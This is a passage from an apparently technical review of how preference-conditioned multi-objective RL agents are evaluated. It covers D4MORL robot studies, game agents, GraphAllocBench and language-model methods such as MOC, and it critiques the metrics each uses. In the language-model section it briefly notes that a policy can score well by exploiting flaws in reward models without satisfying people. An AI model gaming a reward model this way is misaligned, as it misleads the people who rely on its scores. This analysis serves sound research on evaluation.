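| Hopper-3obj, Narrow | 3.32 | 3.37 | 2.24 | 2.38 |

On the Shattered data, hypervolume barely differs between the methods. With two objectives, MODULI's hypervolume is at most about 1% higher than the baseline's, while its return deviation on Hopper is a fifth of the baseline's. Deleting 30% of the Hopper trajectories did not lower the baseline's hypervolume, which was 2.02 on the complete data and 2.06 afterwards.

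The Narrow cut has a clearer effect. Compared with the complete data, it lowered the baseline's hypervolume by 2% to 6% and MODULI's by up to 6%, with the largest fall on Hopper-3obj. These cuts are still mild compared with D4MORL's own low-entropy data, which clusters preferences near the centre. On HalfCheetah's amateur data, the Narrow cut reduced MORvS(P)'s hypervolume from 5.77 to 5.55, while the low-entropy data reduced it to 4.80.

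On Hopper's Narrow data, MODULI has the higher hypervolume (2.04 against 1.98) but a much worse return deviation (2.42 against 1.37). MODULI has the worse return deviation in four of the 24 comparisons on cut expert and amateur data. All four involve Narrow data, and MODULI has the higher hypervolume in each. A variant of MODULI that steers the planner differently had the reverse result on Hopper's Narrow data, with a lower hypervolume of 1.95 but a better return deviation of 1.11.

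MODULI may have extended the front with some of its responses while giving many held-out users the wrong trade-off. Alternatively, the predictor may be wrong about Hopper, where it was trained on only 223 trajectories. Measuring delivered utility at the held-out preferences would help to distinguish these explanations, because it needs no predicted return vector. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* treats expected utility as inapplicable to D4MORL because feedback could not be collected from users. That reason is weak when utility is linear, since the preference vector already determines how much each return is worth.

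### FP2

Yang and colleagues train FP2 in two stages. It first learns from the 70% of trajectories left after the cut, both good and bad. It then trains on a small selection of the best: the undominated trajectories and those that become undominated once the first group is removed. For Ant's expert data, this selection contains 264 trajectories. Like MODULI, FP2 turns noise into a planned trajectory. It also receives the preference as text, which a fixed template produces from the weights. For example, the text might be an instruction to put speed far ahead of energy efficiency.

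They compared the result with their own rerun of MODULI in 36 settings. Alongside the 0.98% median gain in hypervolume mentioned earlier, sparsity improved by a median of 29.44%. A third of the settings use the complete data, where there is no removed region to generalise to. Splitting the published scores by dataset gives a better idea of where the gains come from:

| Data | Median hypervolume gain | Median sparsity gain |
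|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.4% | 40% |
| Shattered | 0.6% | 15% |
| Narrow | 1.8% | 44% |

The hypervolume gains are largest on Narrow data, as expected if FP2 extrapolates better. The sparsity gains are poor evidence of generalisation because they are nearly as large on complete data and smallest where the data had gaps to fill.

The comparison between FP2 and MODULI also depends on whether it uses MODULI's original scores or those from the rerun. On Ant's expert Narrow data, FP2 scored 6.24, which is higher than MODULI's 6.18 in the rerun but lower than its 6.36 in the original study.

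Two details of the protocol are unclear. An appendix describes the 70% as "randomly" retained, but random deletion would thin the data without leaving any gap. The main text describes the same Shattered and Narrow cuts as the MODULI study, so this may just be loose wording. The researchers also choose which version of the network to keep by its hypervolume and, in later stages, its preference alignment. If they measure these on the test grid, the held-out preferences help select the policy and are no longer fully held out.

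### The preference alignment score

Yang and colleagues don't report return deviation. They propose a preference alignment score instead:

PAS = ½ × [ 1 + cos( y* − p, y − p ) ]

Here y is the agent's return vector, y* is a reference point on the front and p is the preference vector. The formula compares the direction from p to y* with the direction from p to y. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are opposite.

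On Hopper's expert Shattered data, MODULI's hypervolume is 2.07, almost equal to the best value of 2.08, but its alignment score is only 0.43. FP2 has the best hypervolume and an alignment score of 0.56. An earlier stage of FP2 has a lower hypervolume, 2.01, but an alignment score of 0.92. Taken at face value, these results mean that the methods with the best fronts often fail to deliver the requested trade-off.

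The score may not be reliable because it depends on subtracting a weight from a return, which is hard to justify. A weight is a share of importance and a return is an amount of reward, so their difference has no clear meaning. If the returns are in the thousands, subtracting a weight below 1 changes almost nothing, and the score for positive returns can't fall much below 0.5. MODULI scored 0.43, so the study probably rescaled the returns, perhaps to between 0 and 1. At that scale, the subtraction has a large effect on the score.

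Rescaling the running example this way turns A into (1, 0) and C into (0, 1). At w = 0.9, the preference vector is (0.9, 0.1) and the correct answer is A. An agent that returns (0.91, 0.09) gets a perfect score of 1, but one that returns (0.89, 0.11) gets 0 because its return lies on the other side of the preference vector. In the original units, the two agents' utilities are 8.45 and 8.31. At w = 1, A coincides with the preference vector, so the score for the correct answer is undefined.

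The Hopper result is also puzzling because MODULI's alignment fell even at preferences whose training data was intact. Alignment was 0.99 on the complete data, but averaged 0.43 over the whole grid when regions were removed. If it had stayed at 0.99 wherever training data remained and dropped to 0 throughout the gaps, the average would still have been about 0.69. MODULI ranks first of four methods on return deviation for this task, although those figures come from different training runs. The low alignment is a good reason to inspect the individual responses, but it doesn't establish that they are misaligned.

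The study's formal definition of alignment can't resolve the matter. It applies to a preference that lies between a lower and a higher one, where "higher" means at least as large in every weight. If each vector's weights sum to one, two vectors can meet that condition only if they are identical.

### Dilution

Both studies measure hypervolume and sparsity over the full test grid, and an evaluator can also compute an average such as expected utility over it. Most of those test preferences may have close neighbours in the training data, and good results on them can hide failures in the removed regions.

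Suppose an agent for the running example trains on weights from 0.15 to 0.85, and plays the best policy throughout that range and B outside it. Users in the held-out regions lose 2.3 on average. Over the full range the average loss is only 0.7, because 70% of users lose nothing. Hypervolume doesn't change, since the agent still reaches A and C at preferences it trained on.

Counting badly served preferences is less prone to dilution than averaging. Bonin and colleagues count a preference towards abandoned preference mass when the agent's utility is below 90% of a baseline's. With the correct agent as the baseline, this agent abandons 30% of the range, which is the entire held-out region, while its average utility is only 9% lower. The abandoned mass would be zero if it were calculated from the agent's front alone, because that front contains A, B and C.

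The removed regions may make up much less than 30% of the test grids. The first weight runs from 0 to 1 across D4MORL's 501 test vectors, but only from 0.32 to 0.56 in the Hopper data. If the later studies kept that grid, about 37 of the 501 vectors fall in the removed regions. Another 380 or so lie outside the range of even the complete data, so they can't show the effect of removing those regions.

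The remedy is to score the held-out regions separately. Yang and colleagues do this for FP2 before and after training it for 1,000 steps on good trajectories from those regions. The table shows hypervolume on expert data.

| Task | Shattered, before | Shattered, after | Narrow, before | Narrow, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.70 | 5.83 | 5.40 | 5.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.69 | 5.73 | 5.47 | 5.54 |
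| Hopper | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Walker2d | 4.87 | 5.05 | 2.46 | 3.93 |
| Swimmer | 3.03 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 2.91 |
| Hopper-3obj | 3.63 | 3.66 | 2.42 | 2.55 |

Only the "before" columns test generalisation, because the extra training includes the held-out preferences. The "after" columns show how much better the same network could have done. In the Shattered gaps, FP2 had little left to learn, since training on the missing data improves hypervolume by less than 4%, and on Hopper it lowers hypervolume slightly.

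Extrapolation is harder. On Walker2d's Narrow data, the extra training raises FP2's hypervolume by 60%, from 2.46 to 3.93. A new network trained for the same 1,000 steps on only the held-out data reaches 3.65, so FP2, despite its extensive earlier training, had scored lower than a network trained briefly on the right data. The full-grid score doesn't reveal this problem, because FP2 scores 5.22 whether it trains on the Narrow data or the complete data.

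Full-grid and held-out hypervolumes can't be compared directly, since a smaller set of preferences usually covers less volume. The comparison before and after training avoids this problem. But the held-out table omits MODULI, so no published score shows which of the two methods performs better on the removed preferences.

### From held-out preferences to held-out robots

The results support only the conclusion that policies trained on recorded data can fill short gaps in a smooth trade-off between two objectives and sometimes extend it a little beyond its ends. All six tasks are simulated locomotion tasks with compact numerical inputs, and Hopper and Hopper-3obj use the same robot. None tests a gap where the best behaviour differs in kind from the best behaviour for neighbouring preferences, or the many directions in which data can be missing with ten objectives. Yuan and colleagues name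 image inputs and non-linear preferences as open problems.

Both studies report three seeds. An appendix to the MODULI study calls these "three rounds of evaluation", which may mean that one trained policy was evaluated three times. If so, the reported spread leaves out variation between training runs. For Ant's Narrow data, the reported spread rounds to zero, yet the rerun differed from the original by 3%. A small lead on one task is weak evidence. Walker2d's 60% improvement is stronger evidence because it is more than ten times the larger of the two scores' reported standard deviations.

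Yang and colleagues also withheld entire environments. They trained FP2 on five of the six tasks, then gave it 1,000 training steps on the sixth. Hypervolume was as follows:

| Withheld task | New network, 1,000 steps | FP2, no steps | FP2, 1,000 steps | MODULI, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.83 | 5.45 | 6.13 | 4.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.86 | 4.65 | 4.95 | 3.82 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 1.15 |
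| Swimmer | 2.45 | 2.95 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| Walker2d | 1.84 | 3.90 | 5.05 | 3.70 |
| Hopper-3obj | 2.80 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 2.55 |

With the short adaptation, FP2 comes first on every task. Without adaptation, its results are mixed and rather odd. When Hopper is withheld, FP2 does worse than the new network, even though training still includes Hopper-3obj, which has the same physics and two of the same objectives. Yang and colleagues report that the two Hopper tasks conflict when trained together, which may explain this result. When Ant is withheld, FP2 reaches 85% of the score it gets with full Ant data, even though no similar four-legged robot remains in training.

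Some of the hypervolume also requires no skill. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward formulas, a HalfCheetah that stands still for 500 steps earns 500 for speed and 2,500 for saving energy. This gives a hypervolume of 1.25 on the table's scale, measured from zero.

It is also unclear whether FP2 transfers general knowledge about trade-offs or only knowledge of how simulated robots move. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated these explanations. A control given the same trajectories without preference labels would help separate them.

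A last exploratory test compared FP2 and MODULI on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing an object, that neither had been trained on. FP2's average hypervolume was 1.52 and MODULI's was 1.39. The objectives were speed of movement and control cost, so an arm could score well without completing its task.

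## Experiments that test the metrics

In the robot studies, hypervolume and the preference-based metrics often disagreed. There was no independent measure of how well the agents followed their preferences, so the results couldn't show which metric was right. One way to test a metric is to apply it to agents whose behaviour is partly known beforehand, such as an agent that never receives the preference and so can't respond to it.

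### Agents that cannot see the preference

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared three agents based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The conditioned agent, MOPPO, receives the preference vector with each observation. It estimates a separate value for each objective and uses the preference vector to weight these estimates when it updates its policy. A second version of MOPPO trains in the same way but does not receive the vector, so it learns one compromise for the average preference. The third agent is ordinary PPO, which learns from a single reward.

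The agents played Tetris, a version of Snake in which 256 snakes compete for food and can eat each other's remains, and a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) game between two teams of five. In each game, the best of 30 conditioned agents played a batch of episodes under each of the 30 test preferences. The best of 30 agents of each blind type also played 30 batches.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
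|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | PPO, blind | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | MOPPO, blind | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | MOPPO, conditioned | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO, blind | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake | MOPPO, blind | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake | MOPPO, conditioned | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO, blind | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| Tetris | MOPPO, blind | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
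| Tetris | MOPPO, conditioned | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

PPO has the highest hypervolume and expected utility in both Snake and the MOBA game, although it can't respond to preferences. In the MOBA game, its hypervolume is 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the conditioned agent. Choosing the agent with the highest score on either metric would therefore not identify the one that adapts best.

Hypervolume still correctly indicates that PPO plays the MOBA game better. If the rescaled returns run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is −0.1 on each objective, the largest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. PPO's hypervolume is so close to this limit that at least one of its batches must be within 0.1 of the maximum on all three objectives at once, so few users, if any, would get much more from the conditioned agent.

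Comparing PPO with MOPPO mixes differences in skill with the effect of conditioning. Comparing the two versions of MOPPO isolates that effect, because they differ only in whether they see the preference. The conditioned version has the higher hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games. But the size of its lead is a poor guide to how well it responds to the preference. In Tetris, where it responds well to every weight, its expected utility is only 2% higher. In Snake, its hypervolume is more than three times as high, although it responds badly to two of the three weights.

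Tuning may also have affected the rankings. The researchers used PPO's default settings in Snake and the MOBA game, and searched for good MOPPO settings only in Tetris. Tetris is also the only game where the conditioned agent beats PPO on hypervolume and expected utility.

The expected utility column has two further problems. It uses the best-available formula, so it doesn't measure the utility users of the conditioned agent would receive. *One Policy, Many Styles* cites the paper as a source for its expected utility but uses the delivered formula. The column also uses raw returns, and *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) cautions that differing reward scales can bias expected utility. In the MOBA game, the much larger tower reward may dominate the average.

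Sparsity separates the agents most clearly, at 0.007 to 0.023 for the conditioned agent and at most 0.0006 for the blind ones. But lower sparsity is usually considered better, so the conditioned agent ranks last in every game even though it is the only one that responds to preferences.

### Testing rank correlation

On Spearman's rank correlation, the remedy that de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose, the conditioned agent's coefficients were:

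| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing combinations: 0.87 | Dropping pieces quickly: 0.73 | Rotating pieces: 0.70 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience: 0.74 | Avoiding death: 0.52 | Destroying towers: 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoiding death: 0.96 | Eating food: −0.16 | Eating remains: −0.66 |

The other metrics can't be used to tell which weights work. All three weights work in Tetris, but in Snake, a higher weight on eating remains is associated with eating fewer of them. The researchers suspect a problem with the reward design.

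The MOBA results also show why rank correlation isn't enough by itself. The conditioned agent responds well to the weight on experience, but PPO plays so much better that almost every user should prefer it. An evaluator who used only rank correlation would choose the conditioned agent, which gives those users more control but worse results.

The experiment doesn't fully test whether the metric can identify a blind agent, because the researchers report no coefficients for the blind agents. Their code omits the coefficient when the returns barely vary. A stricter test would pair each blind agent's thirty batches with the thirty preference vectors, as if the agent had received them. If the returns vary at random, the coefficient should lie between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases. The conditioned agent's coefficients for towers and food are both within that range, so this test couldn't distinguish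 it from a blind agent on those objectives.

With three objectives, even an optimal agent can have low coefficients, as the walking robot showed. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023), in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, studied a related property of exact optimisation. They started from a method that calculates the next weights to try from the solutions it has already found. With two objectives, the new solution always lies between the two old ones on both objectives. They prove that with three or more objectives, the new solution can fall outside the range of the old ones. The method involves no learning, so a training fault can't be the cause.

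The reward sizes in Snake suggest how a sensible agent could get a negative coefficient. Eating remains earns 0.01 and eating food earns 0.1. Even with 80% of the weight on remains and 10% on food, food is worth more to the agent (0.01 against 0.008). So over most of the simplex, raising the weight on remains mainly reduces the weights on food and on avoiding death. With less weight on avoiding death, the snake may take more risks, die sooner and eat fewer remains.

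A better test would raise the weight on remains while keeping the ratio of the other two weights fixed, so that the monotonicity inequality applies. But the inequality assumes a fixed environment. If one network controls all 256 snakes, changing its preference also changes the competition each snake faces.

The coefficient for towers may be low for a different reason. Attacking towers earns so much reward that it could be worthwhile at almost any weight, leaving little room for the return to rise. De las Heras Molins and colleagues find that some returns level off above a certain weight.

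Each coefficient describes one selected agent, so the table doesn't show how much controllability varies between training runs. Neither of the selection criteria, game performance and return under equal weights, measures responsiveness, so a more controllable agent may be among the 29 that the researchers set aside. (They mark the 0.52 as significant at the 0.001 level, but with thirty pairs its p-value would be about 0.003.)

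De las Heras Molins and colleagues present rank correlation as a complement to the existing metrics. This is reasonable because delivered utility measures how good the results are, and the correlation helps find which weights had an effect.

Some pairs of metrics can still fail to detect an agent that ignores its preference input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports a "preference gap", the difference between the best-served and worst-served preferences. It warns that the gap can be small because a policy ignores the preference, so it considers the gap together with the lowest utility at any tested preference and the front. In the running example, the constant agent has a gap of 0 and the correct agent a gap of 3, and the lowest utility is 7 for both. Judged on the gap and lowest utility alone, without the front or an average utility, the constant agent looks better.

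### Counting the preferences an agent abandons

A September 2026 study by Bonin and colleagues also tested metrics. It found that relabelling stored experience lowered expected utility in 19 of 36 settings and raised it in one. Each setting pairs one of four algorithms with one of nine simulated control tasks. The effects ranged from −4.03 to +1.03, measured as the change in average utility divided by the standard deviation between training runs.

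Part of the initial damage came from a flaw in the usual relabelling formula, which turns negative returns into zeros. Energy costs are always negative, so the relabelled preferences never gave any weight to saving energy. On four tasks, between 86% and 100% of the relabelled vectors were at a vertex or at equal weights. Rescaling each objective by its lowest and highest values fixed this, and the effect on the two-objective Ant task went from −1.41 to +0.04. The 19 harmed settings are those where the damage remained after this correction.

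The researchers then asked whether the agents had stopped serving parts of the preference simplex. They used two metrics, both calculated from the agent's final front. The first, effective coverage, is the effective number of different trade-offs on offer:

C = exp( −Σ_k s_k ln s_k )

Here s_k is the share of preferences for which the k-th return vector on the front is best. If three return vectors are each best for a third of the preferences, C is 3. If one is best for 80% and two others for 10% each, C is 1.9. If a single return vector is best everywhere, C is 1.

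The second is abandoned preference mass, with an agent trained without relabelling as the baseline:

APM = share of p for which U_S(p) < 0.9 × U_0(p)

U_S(p) is the highest utility available at p from the agent's front, and U_0(p) is the same for the baseline.

In the 32 settings with usable fronts, relabelling reduced average effective coverage from 2.6 to 1.9. In the harmed settings, it abandoned 69% of the preference simplex on average. Abandoned mass had a rank correlation of −0.73 with the effect on utility, so settings with more abandoned mass generally lost more utility. The correlation for effective coverage was weaker, at +0.40.

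Effective coverage tracks the damage less closely because it doesn't measure how good the returns are. Dividing every return by ten leaves it unchanged. Similarly, when CAPQL, one of the four algorithms, trained on the two-objective Hopper task, the front stayed diverse, but utility fell below 90% of the baseline at every preference, so the abandoned mass was 100%. On the Ant task, by contrast, relabelling raised another algorithm's average utility from 108 to 124 by concentrating on a good part of the front, and the abandoned mass was only 10%.

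The gap between the two correlations is weaker evidence than it looks, because abandoned mass and expected utility use the same fronts and the same grid of preferences, which almost guarantees a strong correlation. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned mass restates the harm and doesn't independently explain it. It is still useful for showing how widely a loss is spread.

Abandoned mass also does not detect wrong responses, because U_S(p) depends only on the realised front. The swapped agent would have an abandoned mass of zero, although two-thirds of its users get less than 90% of the correct agent's utility. The 69% figure may therefore be too low. Using the return that each preference actually produced would fix this, and it needs no extra episodes if the evaluator has recorded which return belongs to which preference.

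The evidence about the cause comes mainly from experiments that change the relabelling. With CAPQL on the two-objective Hopper task, relabelling a quarter or half of the experience did no visible harm, but relabelling three-quarters had an effect of −0.49 and relabelling all of it had an effect of −3.48. This suggests that the network can still handle preferences across the whole simplex as long as a sizeable share of its training data retains the requested preferences.

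Mixing the requested preference back in, to repair the damage from relabelling, cut abandoned mass in the harmed settings to 6% and recovered 87% of the lost effective coverage. It did not clearly restore three of these settings, but relabelling had done relatively little damage there, so recovery was hard to measure. The mixture also made one previously unaffected setting worse.

The researchers also tested whether noisy labels caused the damage. If so, discarding relabelled data with large prediction errors should have been an effective repair. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, this filter recovered only 62% of the loss, while mixing recovered 87% and 117%. Prediction errors were also smaller on relabelled data than on the original data in 34 of the 36 settings. The networks had learned the relabelled preferences well, so the problem was more likely too little training on the others.

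### Why an earlier study found gains

*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) added relabelling to CAPQL and tested it on six tasks. It reported that hypervolume rose in five tasks and expected utility in four. Bonin and colleagues later used all six tasks with the same algorithm.

| Task | Expected utility without relabelling, January study | Expected utility with relabelling, January study | Standardised effect, September study |
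|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, two objectives | 2,371 | 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker2d | 1,056 | 1,321 | −2.16 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,617 | 1,603 | −0.63 |
| Humanoid | 323 | 1,613 | +0.12 |
| Ant, two objectives | 1,823 | 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 | 22.1 | −0.48 |

The studies disagree most on Hopper and Walker2d, but they tested slightly different methods. The January study kept the original experience and added relabelled copies, which made up between 30% and 70% of each training batch. The September results on Hopper suggest that relabelling up to half of the data is harmless. The January study also sampled some new preferences at random near the requested one, and sometimes removed labels that fitted the achieved returns poorly. According to that study, naive relabelling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly.

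Both findings could therefore be correct if relabelling helps in moderation but does harm when it is near-total. However, Bonin and colleagues also describe storing relabelled experience alongside the original, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the damage requires near-total replacement. Anyone repeating the comparison should log the share of each preference type in the training batches.

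The statistical evidence is stronger in the September study, which used at least 16 training runs for nearly every setting. The January study used five runs, though it trained for twice as long. Its Humanoid result is too large to dismiss as noise, but its Hopper baseline varied so much between runs that a 52% rise in hypervolume wasn't statistically significant.

Hypervolume also exaggerates how much some of the January changes would matter to an average user. On HalfCheetah, it fell by 31% while expected utility fell by 1%. On Swimmer, it nearly doubled, from 0.0054 million to 0.0104 million, while expected utility stayed the same. The reference point was −100 on both objectives, so a swimmer that doesn't move and earns about zero on each would score 0.0100 million. The Swimmer result is one of the five hypervolume gains, but it is poor evidence of better control.

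### Judging every response

A user who supplies one preference gets one response, so the reliability of each response matters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GraphAllocBench* that hypervolume doesn't measure this reliability, because an agent's best responses can give it a high hypervolume even when its other responses are poor.

Their benchmark has 19 problems based on running a city, each with two to five objectives. At each step, the agent adds or removes one unit of production for a demand such as a food bank, which uses or frees the resources needed to meet that demand. Some problems include sudden jumps in reward, and others give no reward on an objective until production passes a threshold.

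Jiang and colleagues check the reliability of individual responses by calculating the proportion of non-dominated solutions. They run the agent on an evenly spaced grid of preferences and count the responses that aren't dominated by any of its others. This doesn't require the true front. The earlier agent that returned (2, 2) for twenty of thirty preferences lost no hypervolume, but this metric would show the problem because only a third of its responses are non-dominated.

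The proportion can fall when an agent improves. If all thirty responses are (2, 2), none dominates another and the proportion is 100%. If one response then improves to (7, 7), it dominates the other 29 and the proportion drops to 3%. The metric also doesn't measure how much worse a dominated response is, so a slightly worse response counts the same as a terrible one. Jiang and colleagues therefore read it alongside hypervolume, and suggest that a high proportion with a low hypervolume can mean the agent is stuck in a local optimum.

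Their other metric, the ordering score, measures whether the agent follows the preference. The evaluator raises one objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps and divides the remaining weight at random among the others. Spearman's coefficient measures how closely the returns follow an increasing order. The evaluator rescales the coefficient so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, and averages the result over all objectives and repeated sweeps. A score of 0.5 therefore means no consistent relationship between weight and returns.

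The published procedure compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves, not with the weights. Plateaus therefore don't lower the score, and the correct agent in the running example scores 1. But the procedure also assigns 1 when the returns don't change at all, so the constant agent would get a perfect score for following preferences that it ignores. An agent whose return is higher at the lowest weight of an eleven-step sweep and constant at the others would score 0.45. Giving constant returns a score of 0.5, or reporting them separately, would prevent the constant agent from getting a perfect score.

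The results below come from three of the problems. Hypervolume is given as a fraction of the ideal, and each value is an average over five training runs. PCPL-PPO is the benchmark's own conditioned agent, Pareto Set Learning is a competing method, and Envelope Q-learning is the algorithm Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced in 2019.

| Problem | Method | Hypervolume | Non-dominated proportion | Ordering score |
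|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Pareto Set Learning | 0.994 | 0.221 | 0.982 |
| 4a | PCPL-PPO | 0.835 | 0.297 | 0.862 |
| 5c | Pareto Set Learning | 0.924 | 0.266 | 0.647 |
| 5c | PCPL-PPO | 0.898 | 0.859 | 0.916 |
| 1c | Envelope Q-learning | 0.065 | 0.769 | 0.922 |
| 1c | PCPL-PPO | 0.282 | 0.538 | 0.955 |

On problem 5c, Pareto Set Learning has a slightly higher hypervolume than PCPL-PPO, but nearly three-quarters of its responses are dominated (worse than another response it gave). PCPL-PPO has far fewer dominated responses and follows the weights more closely. A user with a single request would probably be better off with PCPL-PPO, but confirming this would require measuring delivered utility.

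Pareto Set Learning's result on problem 4a is harder to interpret. The method finds almost the whole ideal front and follows the weights well, but 78% of its responses are dominated. These responses may be only slightly worse than the ones that dominate them, or they may be much worse for some users. None of the three metrics can distinguish these cases.

On problem 1c, Envelope Q-learning finds less than 7% of the ideal hypervolume but has an ordering score of 0.922. Its hypervolume is the same to three decimal places in all five runs, so it may have converged to the same few outcomes each time. If its returns stayed constant in many sweeps, the rule for constant returns would have inflated its ordering score.

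PCPL-PPO has a different difficulty on this problem, which is that many of its responses earn nothing on one objective and less than the best possible return on the other. Jiang and colleagues explain that when rewards start only above a threshold, an agent may compromise by producing too little to reach it, which wastes the resources.

The metrics also disagree on the largest problems, which have 100 demands and five objectives. On problem 6a, replacing an ordinary network with one designed for graphs raised hypervolume from 3.3 million to 12.9 million but lowered the ordering score from 0.88 to 0.68. Only 6% or 7% of each network's responses were non-dominated. Someone choosing by hypervolume would pick the graph network and not see that it follows the weights less reliably.

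Jiang and colleagues ran each method five times, so many of the smaller differences could be noise, and they advise reading the comparisons between methods as trends. They also checked whether the ordering score depends on how they divide the remaining weight. On two of the harder problems, the average score stayed fairly stable as they changed the Dirichlet distribution used to divide the weight.

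The benchmark could also measure each user's regret, which is how far a response falls short of the best achievable score for that user's preference. For the smaller problems, Jiang and colleagues already list every possible allocation to find the ideal hypervolume, and they could use the same list to calculate regret exactly. PCPL-PPO trains on smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, so its regret should use that formula and not a weighted sum.

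## Evidence from language models

In simulated robotics and games, fixed rules supply the rewards. No such rules exist for how helpful or funny an answer is, so developers of language models usually train other models to score them. This complicates every test of unseen preferences, because a policy can score well with these models without satisfying people.

### Weights in the prompt, scores from reward models

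A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward arrives when the response is complete, and it comes from a reward model. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of responses that human raters have compared. It learns a score r for each response, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

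probability that raters prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

With one reward model per objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, every response gets a vector of scores. The average of these vectors over many prompts is the policy's return vector.

The simplest way to condition the policy is to write the weights into the prompt. He et al. put a marker and a number for each reward before the user's question. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park) uses a plain sentence, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Two older methods often serve as baselines. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) converts the weights into target scores and writes those into the prompt. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights.

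The same reward models usually supply both the training signal and the test scores. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they follow the standard practice of using reward models as a proxy. Testing with new weights does not change the reward models, so a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in one can do so at both trained and unseen weights.

### MOC: new weights between close neighbours

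He and colleagues applied their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), to Llama 2 7B, a small open language model. They used two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness.

MOC trains the policy with two goals, to raise the weighted sum of the scores and to match the normalised scores closely to the weights. The matching goal treats weights as proportions, as D4MORL's matching rule does, so it can pull the policy away from what a linear user wants. It also doesn't favour high scores, because the normalisation maps the running average score to 1 and a score one standard deviation below it to 0.5. But adding it to the weighted sum improves control. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Kendall's rank correlation between weights and behaviour was 0.96 with both goals, 0.56 with the weighted sum alone and 0.02 with the matching goal alone.

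The main results come from MOC's eleven training weights, so they measure control and quality but not generalisation:

| Method | Kendall, humour–helpful | Kendall, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| One model per preference (five weights) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
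| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

Three of the four methods have Kendall coefficients at or near the maximum, so the metric can't separate them. Rewarded Soups trains only at the two vertices, so its nine intermediate weights are unseen, and the middle one is 0.5 away from either trained weight. Its responses are still in almost perfect order (a coefficient of 0.96 means one swapped pair out of 55), but it has the lowest hypervolume of the four.

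Part of the reason is how He and colleagues calculate the coefficient. They rank the return vectors by their angle from a reference point, so one number covers both objectives. A policy can get a coefficient of 1.00 by shifting the balance between the two scores slightly at each step, even if one score stays flat while the other keeps moving.

MOC's Kendall coefficient was 1.00 on all four random groups of unseen weights for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. The groups were probably very small. With five weights there are ten pairs to compare, so one swapped pair would give a coefficient of 0.8 and two would give 0.6.

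The hypervolumes are harder to read. He and colleagues report no significant degradation at unseen weights, but they also warn against comparing these hypervolumes with the ones at trained weights, which leaves nothing to measure degradation against. MOC's lead over RiC can be compared, with some caution:

| Objectives | MOC's lead in hypervolume, trained weights | MOC's lead, four unseen groups |
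|---|---|---|
| Humour–helpful | 112% | 2% to 21% |
| Harmless–helpful | 10% | 35% to 60% |

The lead shrinks on one pair of objectives and grows on the other. Generalisation probably does not explain either change, because the number of test weights also changed and the reference point may have changed too.

He and colleagues are right that all these tests are interpolation, because the trained weights include every vertex of the simplex, which puts the whole simplex inside their convex hull. But the tests differ in how far the test weights are from the trained ones. MOC's test weights are multiples of 0.01 and its trained weights are 0.1 apart, so no test weight is more than 0.05 from a trained one. Rewarded Soups interpolates over a much longer distance.

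When test weights are this close to trained ones, the nearest trained preference is a very strong baseline. He and colleagues show example responses at five weights they describe as unseen (0.91, 0.84, 0.60, 0.43 and 0.03). The nearest trained weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. These are all different, so a lookup table of MOC's responses at those weights would keep them in perfect order and also score 1.00. One of the five, 0.60, is in the training list, as about one in ten of the random test weights would be. The experiment shows that MOC doesn't behave erratically between neighbouring weights, but it can't show that MOC has learned more than the table contains. Removing a stretch of weights from training, as the robot studies did, would test that.

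Three objectives leave more room for error. At eleven weight vectors covering the vertices, edges and middle of the triangle of possible weights, MOC's Kendall coefficients were 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. RiC's were 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34 respectively. Even an optimal policy can score below 1 with three objectives, so these figures are stronger evidence that MOC outperforms RiC than of faults in MOC.

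### MAESTRO: choosing the training preferences

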